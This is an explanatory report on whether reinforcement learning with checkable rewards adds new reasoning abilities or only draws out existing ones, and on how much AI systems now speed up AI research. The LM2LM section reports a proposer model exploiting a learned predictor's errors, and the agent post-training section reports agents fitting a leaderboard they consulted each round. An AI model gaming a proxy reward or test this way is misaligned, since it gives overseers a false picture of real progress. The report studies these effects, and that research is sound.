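Such training mostly draws out existing abilities, at least in the short training runs on maths that researchers have studied most closely. The evidence that reinforcement learning also adds abilities is weaker. It comes from longer training and from tests that check a model's reasoning as well as its answers. The difference matters for self-training because drawing out existing abilities stops producing gains once a model reliably does everything it could sometimes do before.

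Suppose training raises a model's score on a 100-problem test from 40 to 60. The model may have learned to solve 20 problems it couldn't solve before. It may have been able to solve them already, but only in one attempt out of ten. Or it may have been finding the right answers all along but writing them in a format the checking program couldn't read. Researchers call it elicitation when training makes a model reliably use an ability it already had. The simplest example is training that corrects the format of the model's answers.

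A model's score can rise substantially just because it learns to format its answers correctly. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths and scored its answers in two ways. Strict scoring required the right answer inside the markers required in training, while lenient scoring ignored the markers. After a short run, strict accuracy had risen from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the share of responses with the markers from 9.2% to 53.3%. Lenient accuracy changed much less, so the strict score alone would overstate how much the model had improved at maths.

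### Giving the model many attempts

To tell rare success from no success at all, researchers let the model try each problem many times. The measure they use, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the chance that it fails 64 times in a row is 0.95^64, or about 4%. So it solves the problem at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time.

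Two models that both score 5% with one attempt can have very different pass@64 scores. If one has a 5% chance on every problem, its pass@64 is 96%. If the other always solves the same 5% of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@64 is still 5%. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model produces, so it can reward correct answers to many more problems in the first model.

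In practice, researchers draw n samples for a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k samples picked from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of four samples is correct, a random pair includes it half the time, since 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

### The sharpening account

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how a model could improve even though a closed loop adds no information. The improvement has to come from information the model already holds but can't easily use.

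Models write one token at a time, which can hide such information. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it splits evenly between three continuations, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 20%. After B it chooses one particular continuation 90% of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. This is the model's most likely answer, but choosing the most likely token at each step misses it by starting with A. Finding the most likely of all possible answers can be intractable, even though computing the probability of any given answer is easy.

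Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards responses it already rates highly. Write π_base(y | x) for the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x. The simplest rating they study is the logarithm of this probability:

r_self(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

Let y*(x) be the highest-rated response to a prompt x. A model counts as sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts, where δ and ε are small.

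One way to sharpen a model is to sample many responses to each prompt and fine-tune it on the highest-rated one. Another is reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. In the ideal case, this training raises each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two responses with probabilities of 60% and 40% would move to 69% and 31% with β = 1, or to 88% and 12% with β = 0.25.

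For this to help, the responses that the base model rates highly must tend to be good ones. Otherwise sharpening entrenches mistakes, as voting does when a wrong answer wins. The base model must also produce good responses often enough for training to find them, which Huang and colleagues measure with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = average over prompts of 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x)

If the best response has a probability of 1 in 10 on half the prompts and 1 in 1,000 on the other half, C_cov is 505, and almost all of that comes from the harder prompts. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks at their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to C_cov. Reinforcement learning that seeks out unusual responses can need fewer samples, given extra assumptions about the model.

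Huang and colleagues also tried the idea without any training. They drew 50 responses per prompt from seven models on six tasks and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. This often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely token at each step.

The theory covers only rewards that come from the model itself. RLVR uses an answer key, which can favour a response that the base model rates low. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, ideal training under the same penalty multiplies the probability of every right answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 0.5, a 5% success rate becomes 28%, but a success rate of zero stays at zero.

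This calculation treats each problem separately. A real network uses the same weights for all problems, so training on one problem could raise the success rate on another from near zero. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran the best-known test. They compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that had gone through RLVR. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem on maths, and also tested coding problems and maths problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually went ahead. On Minerva, a set of maths and physics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved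 about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A more controlled experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 held-out ones. The training used GRPO, the common method that compares each answer's score with the average for its problem.

| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | Held-out problems, 1 attempt | Held-out problems, 256 attempts |
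|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the held-out problems, single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, while the share that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Most of the useful gain came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model gained another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the held-out ones. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps cover the training set about 29 times, so by then the model was probably fitting those particular problems.

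Sharpening would produce this pattern. For example, a test might have two problems, one that the base model solves 60% of the time and one that it solves 2% of the time. Training might raise the first rate to 95% and, by concentrating the model on its usual approach, lower the second to 0.1%. The average score for one attempt would rise from 31% to about 48%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts would fall from almost 100% to about 61%.

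Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently solve more problems than trained models when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large, but their own results are less uniform. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three of the trained models solved slightly more held-out problems than the base model in 256 attempts. On MATH-500, all six did, though by at most 1.2 points. The GRPO model in this comparison was the version trained for 150 steps. Short training hardly changed which problems the model could solve, and the clear loss came with further training.

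On AIME 2024, a hard American math competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model also solved 19 of those. Raising the trained model's randomness to match the base model's didn't close the gap at large k, so lower variety explains only part of the loss.

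The test can detect new abilities. Yue and colleagues applied it to a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model's pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k they tried, so learning from a stronger model can add abilities.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

With enough attempts, a model can hit the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses at each problem would have a 64% chance of getting it right at least once. It would solve about 19 of the 30 problems, as many as the trained model did.

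Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. They first removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without writing any reasoning. Six of the remaining hard problems had a clear verdict, and the base model had at least one sound solution to five of them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it had one for 24 of 25. These samples are small, but they show that the base model's rare successes weren't all luck. Coding is a better check because a random program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests, and the base models caught up there too.

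In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning on a larger scale and came to the opposite conclusion. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers). An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judged each solution several times.

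On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained model. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much less clear on MATH-500 and another competition set, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model can already solve or recall many of the easier problems, and that Minerva's physics questions were too unlike the data used in the additional training.

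They also offer a proof that rewarding answers encourages good reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β (a different β from the penalty above). If a share p of the model's attempts use sound reasoning, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting this average gives the expected scores:

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)

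flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning reaches it 30% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.42. Sound reasoning then scores 0.48 above that average and flawed reasoning 0.12 below it, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though the checker grades only the final answer.

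The proof is correct under its assumptions, but it doesn't count against elicitation. If p is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reward, and if p is small, training makes a rare behaviour common, which is what elicitation means. The proof is also about averages, and a particular flaw that happens to give right answers earns as much reward as sound reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

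The AIME results are harder to dismiss, but their weak point is the judge. It is a small model that learned from another model's long, orderly solutions, so it might accept that style too readily and reject the base model's messier work. Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand, and the gap held even when they required every repeated judgement to be favourable. This addresses random errors by the judge, but not a consistent bias toward one style.

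A finite sample can also miss an ability that exists. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model may therefore be able to solve a problem that only the trained model solved in testing, and the trained model may still be able to solve, though more rarely, a problem it seems to have lost. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would solve every problem given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether an ability was "already there" depends on how many attempts one allows, so any claim that it was or wasn't should state the number of attempts.

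### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly draws out existing abilities, a poor reward might work nearly as well as a good one. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), using rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on problems from one maths collection and varied the reward. When they rewarded wrong answers, they used only the problems whose majority answer was wrong.

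| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all responses, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The gains depended heavily on the model. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of these rewards, including the one for wrong answers. Llama and OLMo models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed the same or got worse unless the reward carried information about correctness. Shao and colleagues also tested TTRL, the voting method, and found that it consistently improved Qwen models but often didn't help other families. Its success on Qwen models is therefore weak evidence that it works in general.

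Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned in pre-training to work through maths problems often by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Before it was trained with random or wrong rewards, it did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. The training raised the share of answers with code above 90%.

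The habit of writing code can't explain all of the improvement. If the model wrote code every time and its answers with code stayed as accurate as before, its overall accuracy would rise from 49.4% to 60.9%. That gain of 11.5 points is about half of the 21.4 points that random rewards produced.

Unfinished answers are one possible explanation. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that up to about 20% of this model's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition, which can stop it from giving a final answer. Putting one worked example in the prompt raised the model's score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, even a prompt unrelated to the task raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. The usual starting score for this model understates what it can do, so almost any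 training that makes its behaviour more stable will look like a large improvement.

Random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction, even though their pushes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60% in one update, but a token at 1% can only reach 1.2%. Behaviours that are already common can therefore gain more than rare ones.

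Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything useful, though it makes the model's output less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They think the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model is. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), one reason strength would help is that a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

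Some of the gain may also come from memorized benchmark problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested whether models had seen the benchmark before. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that no model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues similarly found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

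Memory doesn't explain everything either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though the model almost never reasons in code. They didn't help on the other kinds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it practised on maths problems. When it practised on WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, it barely improved on one maths test and got worse on another. The effect seems to occur only when a model is already fairly good at the kind of problem it practises on.

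*Checking the Checkers* regards the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers train a second copy of the model with uninformative rewards as a control and repeat the experiment on several model families. In the experiment above, correct rewards produced a 29.1-point gain, 7.7 points more than random rewards did, so only those 7.7 points can be due to the information in the rewards.

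### Longer training

Most of these runs lasted a few hundred steps. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, argues that this may be too short for a model to find anything new. Its title claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's "reasoning boundaries". According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had kept to a single subject and stopped before the model had really explored. Liu's team saw new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training, but also acknowledged a decline in pass@k. New patterns of reasoning are some evidence of change, but they matter much less if they don't help the model solve more problems.

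Wen and colleagues also cite a study of another model, AceReason-Nemotron, in which reinforcement learning on maths and code improved pass@k at values of k up to 1,024. The improvement was especially persistent on a recent set of coding problems, where lucky guesses are unlikely. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' result on an earlier version of the same coding test. The two teams studied different models with different training, so the amount or variety of training could explain the disagreement, but neither result shows whether it does.

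A longer run by Du and colleagues shows improvement beyond formatting. They restarted training at the point where their small model had stopped improving and continued for 2,000 steps. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, with the required markers in 98.3% of responses, so formatting was no longer lowering the score. The rise in lenient accuracy means that the model was reaching the right answer more often.

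It is still unclear whether the extra answers were new to the model. In a separate test, Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and gave the base model 64 attempts at each. It solved all 29 at least once and succeeded on 23.5% of attempts on average. This is clear evidence of elicitation, but it comes from a different model and easy problems, so it doesn't show that the base model in the longer run could already solve the problems gained in the extra 2,000 steps.

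### When each account is more likely

Elicitation is the better explanation when training is short, the base model already succeeds occasionally, and nobody has first tried to improve its score with a better prompt. It is even more likely when the benchmark is older than the model. Short training rarely adds new abilities because successes on problems the model can barely solve are too rare to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training gives it eight attempts each time the problem comes up, the chance of at least one success is 0.08%. Almost every time, all eight attempts earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

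New ability becomes more plausible when the training problems range from easy to hard and training lasts long enough to use them. Suppose a problem needs two separate steps, each of which the model gets right 1% of the time. The model solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so 256 attempts have only a 2.5% chance of including a success. Training on easier problems that need just one of the steps can raise each success rate to 50%. The model then solves the two-step problem 25% of the time, although it may never have earned a reward on such a problem. Training has only drawn out steps the model could already sometimes do, but for practical purposes the result is a new ability.

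To show convincingly that training adds abilities, researchers would need problems that require a skill the base model could not have picked up in pre-training, such as applying the rules of an invented formal language. They would have to compare the trained model with a well-prompted base model over many attempts, check the reasoning and include a copy trained on random rewards. None of the experiments described here did all of this. They also used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that AI companies train.

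## How much do AI systems speed up the training of other models?

The best available estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Outside evaluators made this estimate in autumn 2026 and thought the true speed-up could plausibly be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Speed-ups on single tasks are much larger, up to 52 times on one of Anthropic's tests. But speeding up one step does little to speed up the whole process if the other steps take as long as before.

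An AI system can speed up training by writing faster code, which does the same calculations in less time. It can also find a better method, so that a model learns more from the same amount of computing. Or it can speed up research, so that a company finds more such improvements each month. One of these gains doesn't always bring the others. Faster code doesn't make a model learn more from each page of text, and a team that tries ten times as many ideas may not find ten times as many good ones.

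### Faster training code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses Gemini models to rewrite programs and an automatic test to score each new version. One program it improved multiplies matrices during Gemini's own training. This program is a kernel, a low-level routine that runs directly on the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large multiplications into pieces, which made the kernel run 23% faster. According to DeepMind, this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

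The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, and 19% of a twentieth is about 1%. In a three-month training run, that saves a little less than a day.

Anthropic reports much larger gains on a test it runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

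The test measures how long the training code takes to run. The goal, the measure of success and the correctness checks stay the same, so the rise in speedup from 3 times to 52 times is good evidence that the models got better at this task. The comparison with people is less informative, because a researcher who makes the code 4 times faster in a day might get much further in a week.

Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up. DeepMind's engineers had strong reasons to tune Gemini's code before AlphaEvolve worked on it, so saving 1% there may well have been harder than achieving a large speed-up in code that nobody had optimised.

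### Why large speed-ups shrink

If a fraction f of some work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and half of the work becomes ten times as fast. That half now takes 5 hours and the other half still takes 50, so the project takes 55 hours and is about 1.8 times as fast. Making the same half 52 times as fast would make the project about 1.96 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the project would still take 50 hours, so it could never be more than twice as fast.

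The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic's engineers, for example, now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company writes that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures lines of code rather than their value.

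Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't bring the next model four years closer, because Anthropic would not have spent four years on them.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks, but a company can change which tasks it does. If experiments become quick and easy to run, researchers can run many of them and spend less time choosing the best one in advance. The law can therefore understate the gain for a company that reorganises its work around what AI does well.

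### Agents that run the whole training process

When an AI system speeds up only one routine, people still have to run everything else. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out all the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia. The agents changed the training code and data, while ordinary gradient steps changed the weights. The agents competed in a public contest in which models solve logic puzzles by working out a hidden rule.

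In each of four rounds, eight agents received fresh copies of the same training code, which people had written and checked. One agent reran the code unchanged, to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. They launched the training jobs, fixed failures and tested the results. Another agent summarised the findings, and a "meta agent" rewrote the search instructions for the next round.

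| Round | Score on the team's own test | Score on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The agents scored 0.86, which put them eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, and the best human entry at the time scored 0.87. This is a strong result against a real human baseline, though it comes from a single campaign. Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score held-out, but the agents read the leaderboard after every round and used it to choose what to try next, so some of the gain may come from fitting that test. The result also doesn't measure speed. The agents worked for several weeks on clusters of high-end processors, and the paper gives no comparable figures for the human teams.

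In the third round, the agents raised their internal score sharply by training on equation puzzles, but their leaderboard score barely changed. The meta agent then stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked instead for changes that should also raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the puzzle types. The system discovered less here than Shi and colleagues suggest, because the meta agent's permanent rules already required it to trust the leaderboard and watch the gap between the two scores. It did work out for itself where the gap came from and what to try next.

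For a tighter comparison with human work, *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated system against reinforcement learning set-ups that people had engineered, using the same data, code and tests for both. The automated system matched or beat the human set-ups in maths, competitive programming and software engineering. The largest gain was on long software tasks, where a single final score can hide many kinds of failure and the system's detailed study of failed attempts helps most.

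Agents do worse when they have little time and less to start from. PostTrainBench gives an agent a small base model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark. In the first published results, from early 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' developers. The developers had far more time and computing power, but the agent could train for a single test, while the developers' models had to handle many kinds of tasks.

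Some of an agent's apparent skill comes from people. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar ten-hour test and gave an agent workflows and rules based on human experience of training models. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, scored 19.58 with this guidance, up from 12.13 without it.

Agents may also raise a model's score without teaching it anything new. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that post-trained a small Google model for GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Its first attempt scored zero. The agent found that the problem was the model's behavior rather than its knowledge, so it changed the format of the training text and used a different rule to choose the final checkpoint. This was a useful repair, and a human engineer would have done the same. But it drew out knowledge the model already had, which is called elicitation, so a large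 jump in such a score doesn't mean that the agent found a better way to train models.

### Choosing what to try

An agent that can run any experiment still has to pick one. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to make this choice. In their method, LM2LM, a "proposer" suggests a change to the design or training of a small language model, and a second model, the builder, turns the suggestion into code. The small model then trains from scratch. The proposal's gain is

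gain = loss with the standard recipe − loss with the change

Both losses are measured on text kept out of the training data. Each task has a fixed training budget, so a positive gain means the small model learned more from the same budget. The method searches for better recipes rather than faster code.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would be far too expensive here because every reward would require a training run. Lin and colleagues estimate that testing 25,600 proposals at 45 GPU-hours each would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. Instead, they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predict each proposal's gain from the records of 100 real experiments, and they based the rewards on those predictions.

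A model that trains on predictions can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, just as models that vote on their own answers learn to agree without being right. This happened when the records never changed. Early in training, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By step 128, it was right 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The predictor had overrated one change to the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), and the proposer suggested that change more and more often.

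LM2LM guards against this by stopping three times to run the proposals that the predictor rates highest and adding the results to its records. The predictor then stayed right in 61% to 69% of comparisons, which isn't very accurate but was enough to train on. The whole process used 200 real experiments.

The proposer was Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba. The table shows its results on tasks it had not trained on, where the small models were ordinary next-token predictors. Each proposer made four suggestions in each of 60 situations. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

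| Proposer | Average gain | Best of four | Share that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, shown 300 past experiments | 4.0 | 16.5 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 8.8 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 past experiments | 6.2 | 11.3 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39.2% |

A gain of 17.1 means that the small model gives the correct text about 1.2% more probability per byte. After training, the proposer's average gain was nearly three times that of GPT-6 Sol when GPT-6 Sol was given past experiments to read. But the proposer did better in only 31 of 60 situations, so its lead comes from winning by larger margins. This is still valuable to a laboratory that will keep only the best idea.

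The proposer also improved models it hadn't practised on. When Lin and colleagues left the whole Qwen3 family out of training, the proposer's average gain on that family was 53.7, compared with 21.6 for the best alternative. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can learn to improve other models in general, rather than just memorise which tricks suit one of them.

Collecting the training signal cost $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 for the 300 experiments shown to GPT-6 Sol, but reinforcement learning brought the total to $56,100. The process also relied on people to define the tasks and assemble the first experiments, and on stronger models to serve as predictor and builder. The comparison is with other models, not with researchers. The improved small models didn't help make later proposals, so the process didn't compound.

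### Research without a fixed target

LM2LM measures whether a proposal worked with a single number. Much research has no such measure, and the evidence there is more mixed. The best result for AI agents comes from an April 2026 Anthropic project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude-based agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

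The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the research had a fixed target. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

Kirgis and colleagues tested a less defined task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that agents are limited more by their judgement than by their programming.

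Anthropic also tested judgement on a smaller scale. It collected 129 moments from real work when a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier, 51% of the time. But for 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the judging copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

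### What companies measure

Results on single tasks don't measure how fast a whole company is moving, and by 2026 AI companies were publishing broader figures. In September, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes its scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

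Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, so "led" describes how much of a task Claude carried out and doesn't mean Claude decided what the company should work on.

The 26% is hard to interpret. Anthropic derived it from Slack messages and other work records, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. The figure also depends on which tasks are included. Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed the scale, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and describes its list as a first attempt that may have missed some.

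The index also doesn't measure speed, so the same index could correspond to very different speedups. Suppose that 26% of the work, measured by time, becomes ten times as fast because Claude leads it, and that 10% stays at the same speed. If the remaining 64%, where Claude collaborates, becomes 1.2 times as fast, the company works about 1.5 times as fast overall. If that part becomes 3 times as fast, the company works about 3 times as fast.

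That month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. A one-line correction takes little time, but the agent saves hardly any time if someone has to watch it for eight hours in case it needs one.

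### An outside estimate

The most thorough attempt to measure a company's overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to data on training, computing and unreleased models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people did the work and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report on a small news site.

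METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this last figure may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration would look larger than it was.

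METR also gives reasons to doubt any such index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. It also reports that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If so, progress in methods sped up more than overall progress did. For example, if half of the earlier progress came from growing compute and half from better methods, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, then methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

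METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. This is compatible with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which in September reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The blogger thezvi gives that card's estimate as at least 1.5 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave an estimate of 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

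The difference between 1.8 and 2 matters because Anthropic treats a factor of 2 as a warning level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in an August report, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the speedup exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These estimates are too uncertain to show in which month a company crosses such a threshold.

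Staff put the effect much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May 2026 review, METR had also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its sample size and how it framed its questions. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it wouldn't contradict METR's estimate, because making 55% of the work 12 times as fast makes the whole about twice as fast.

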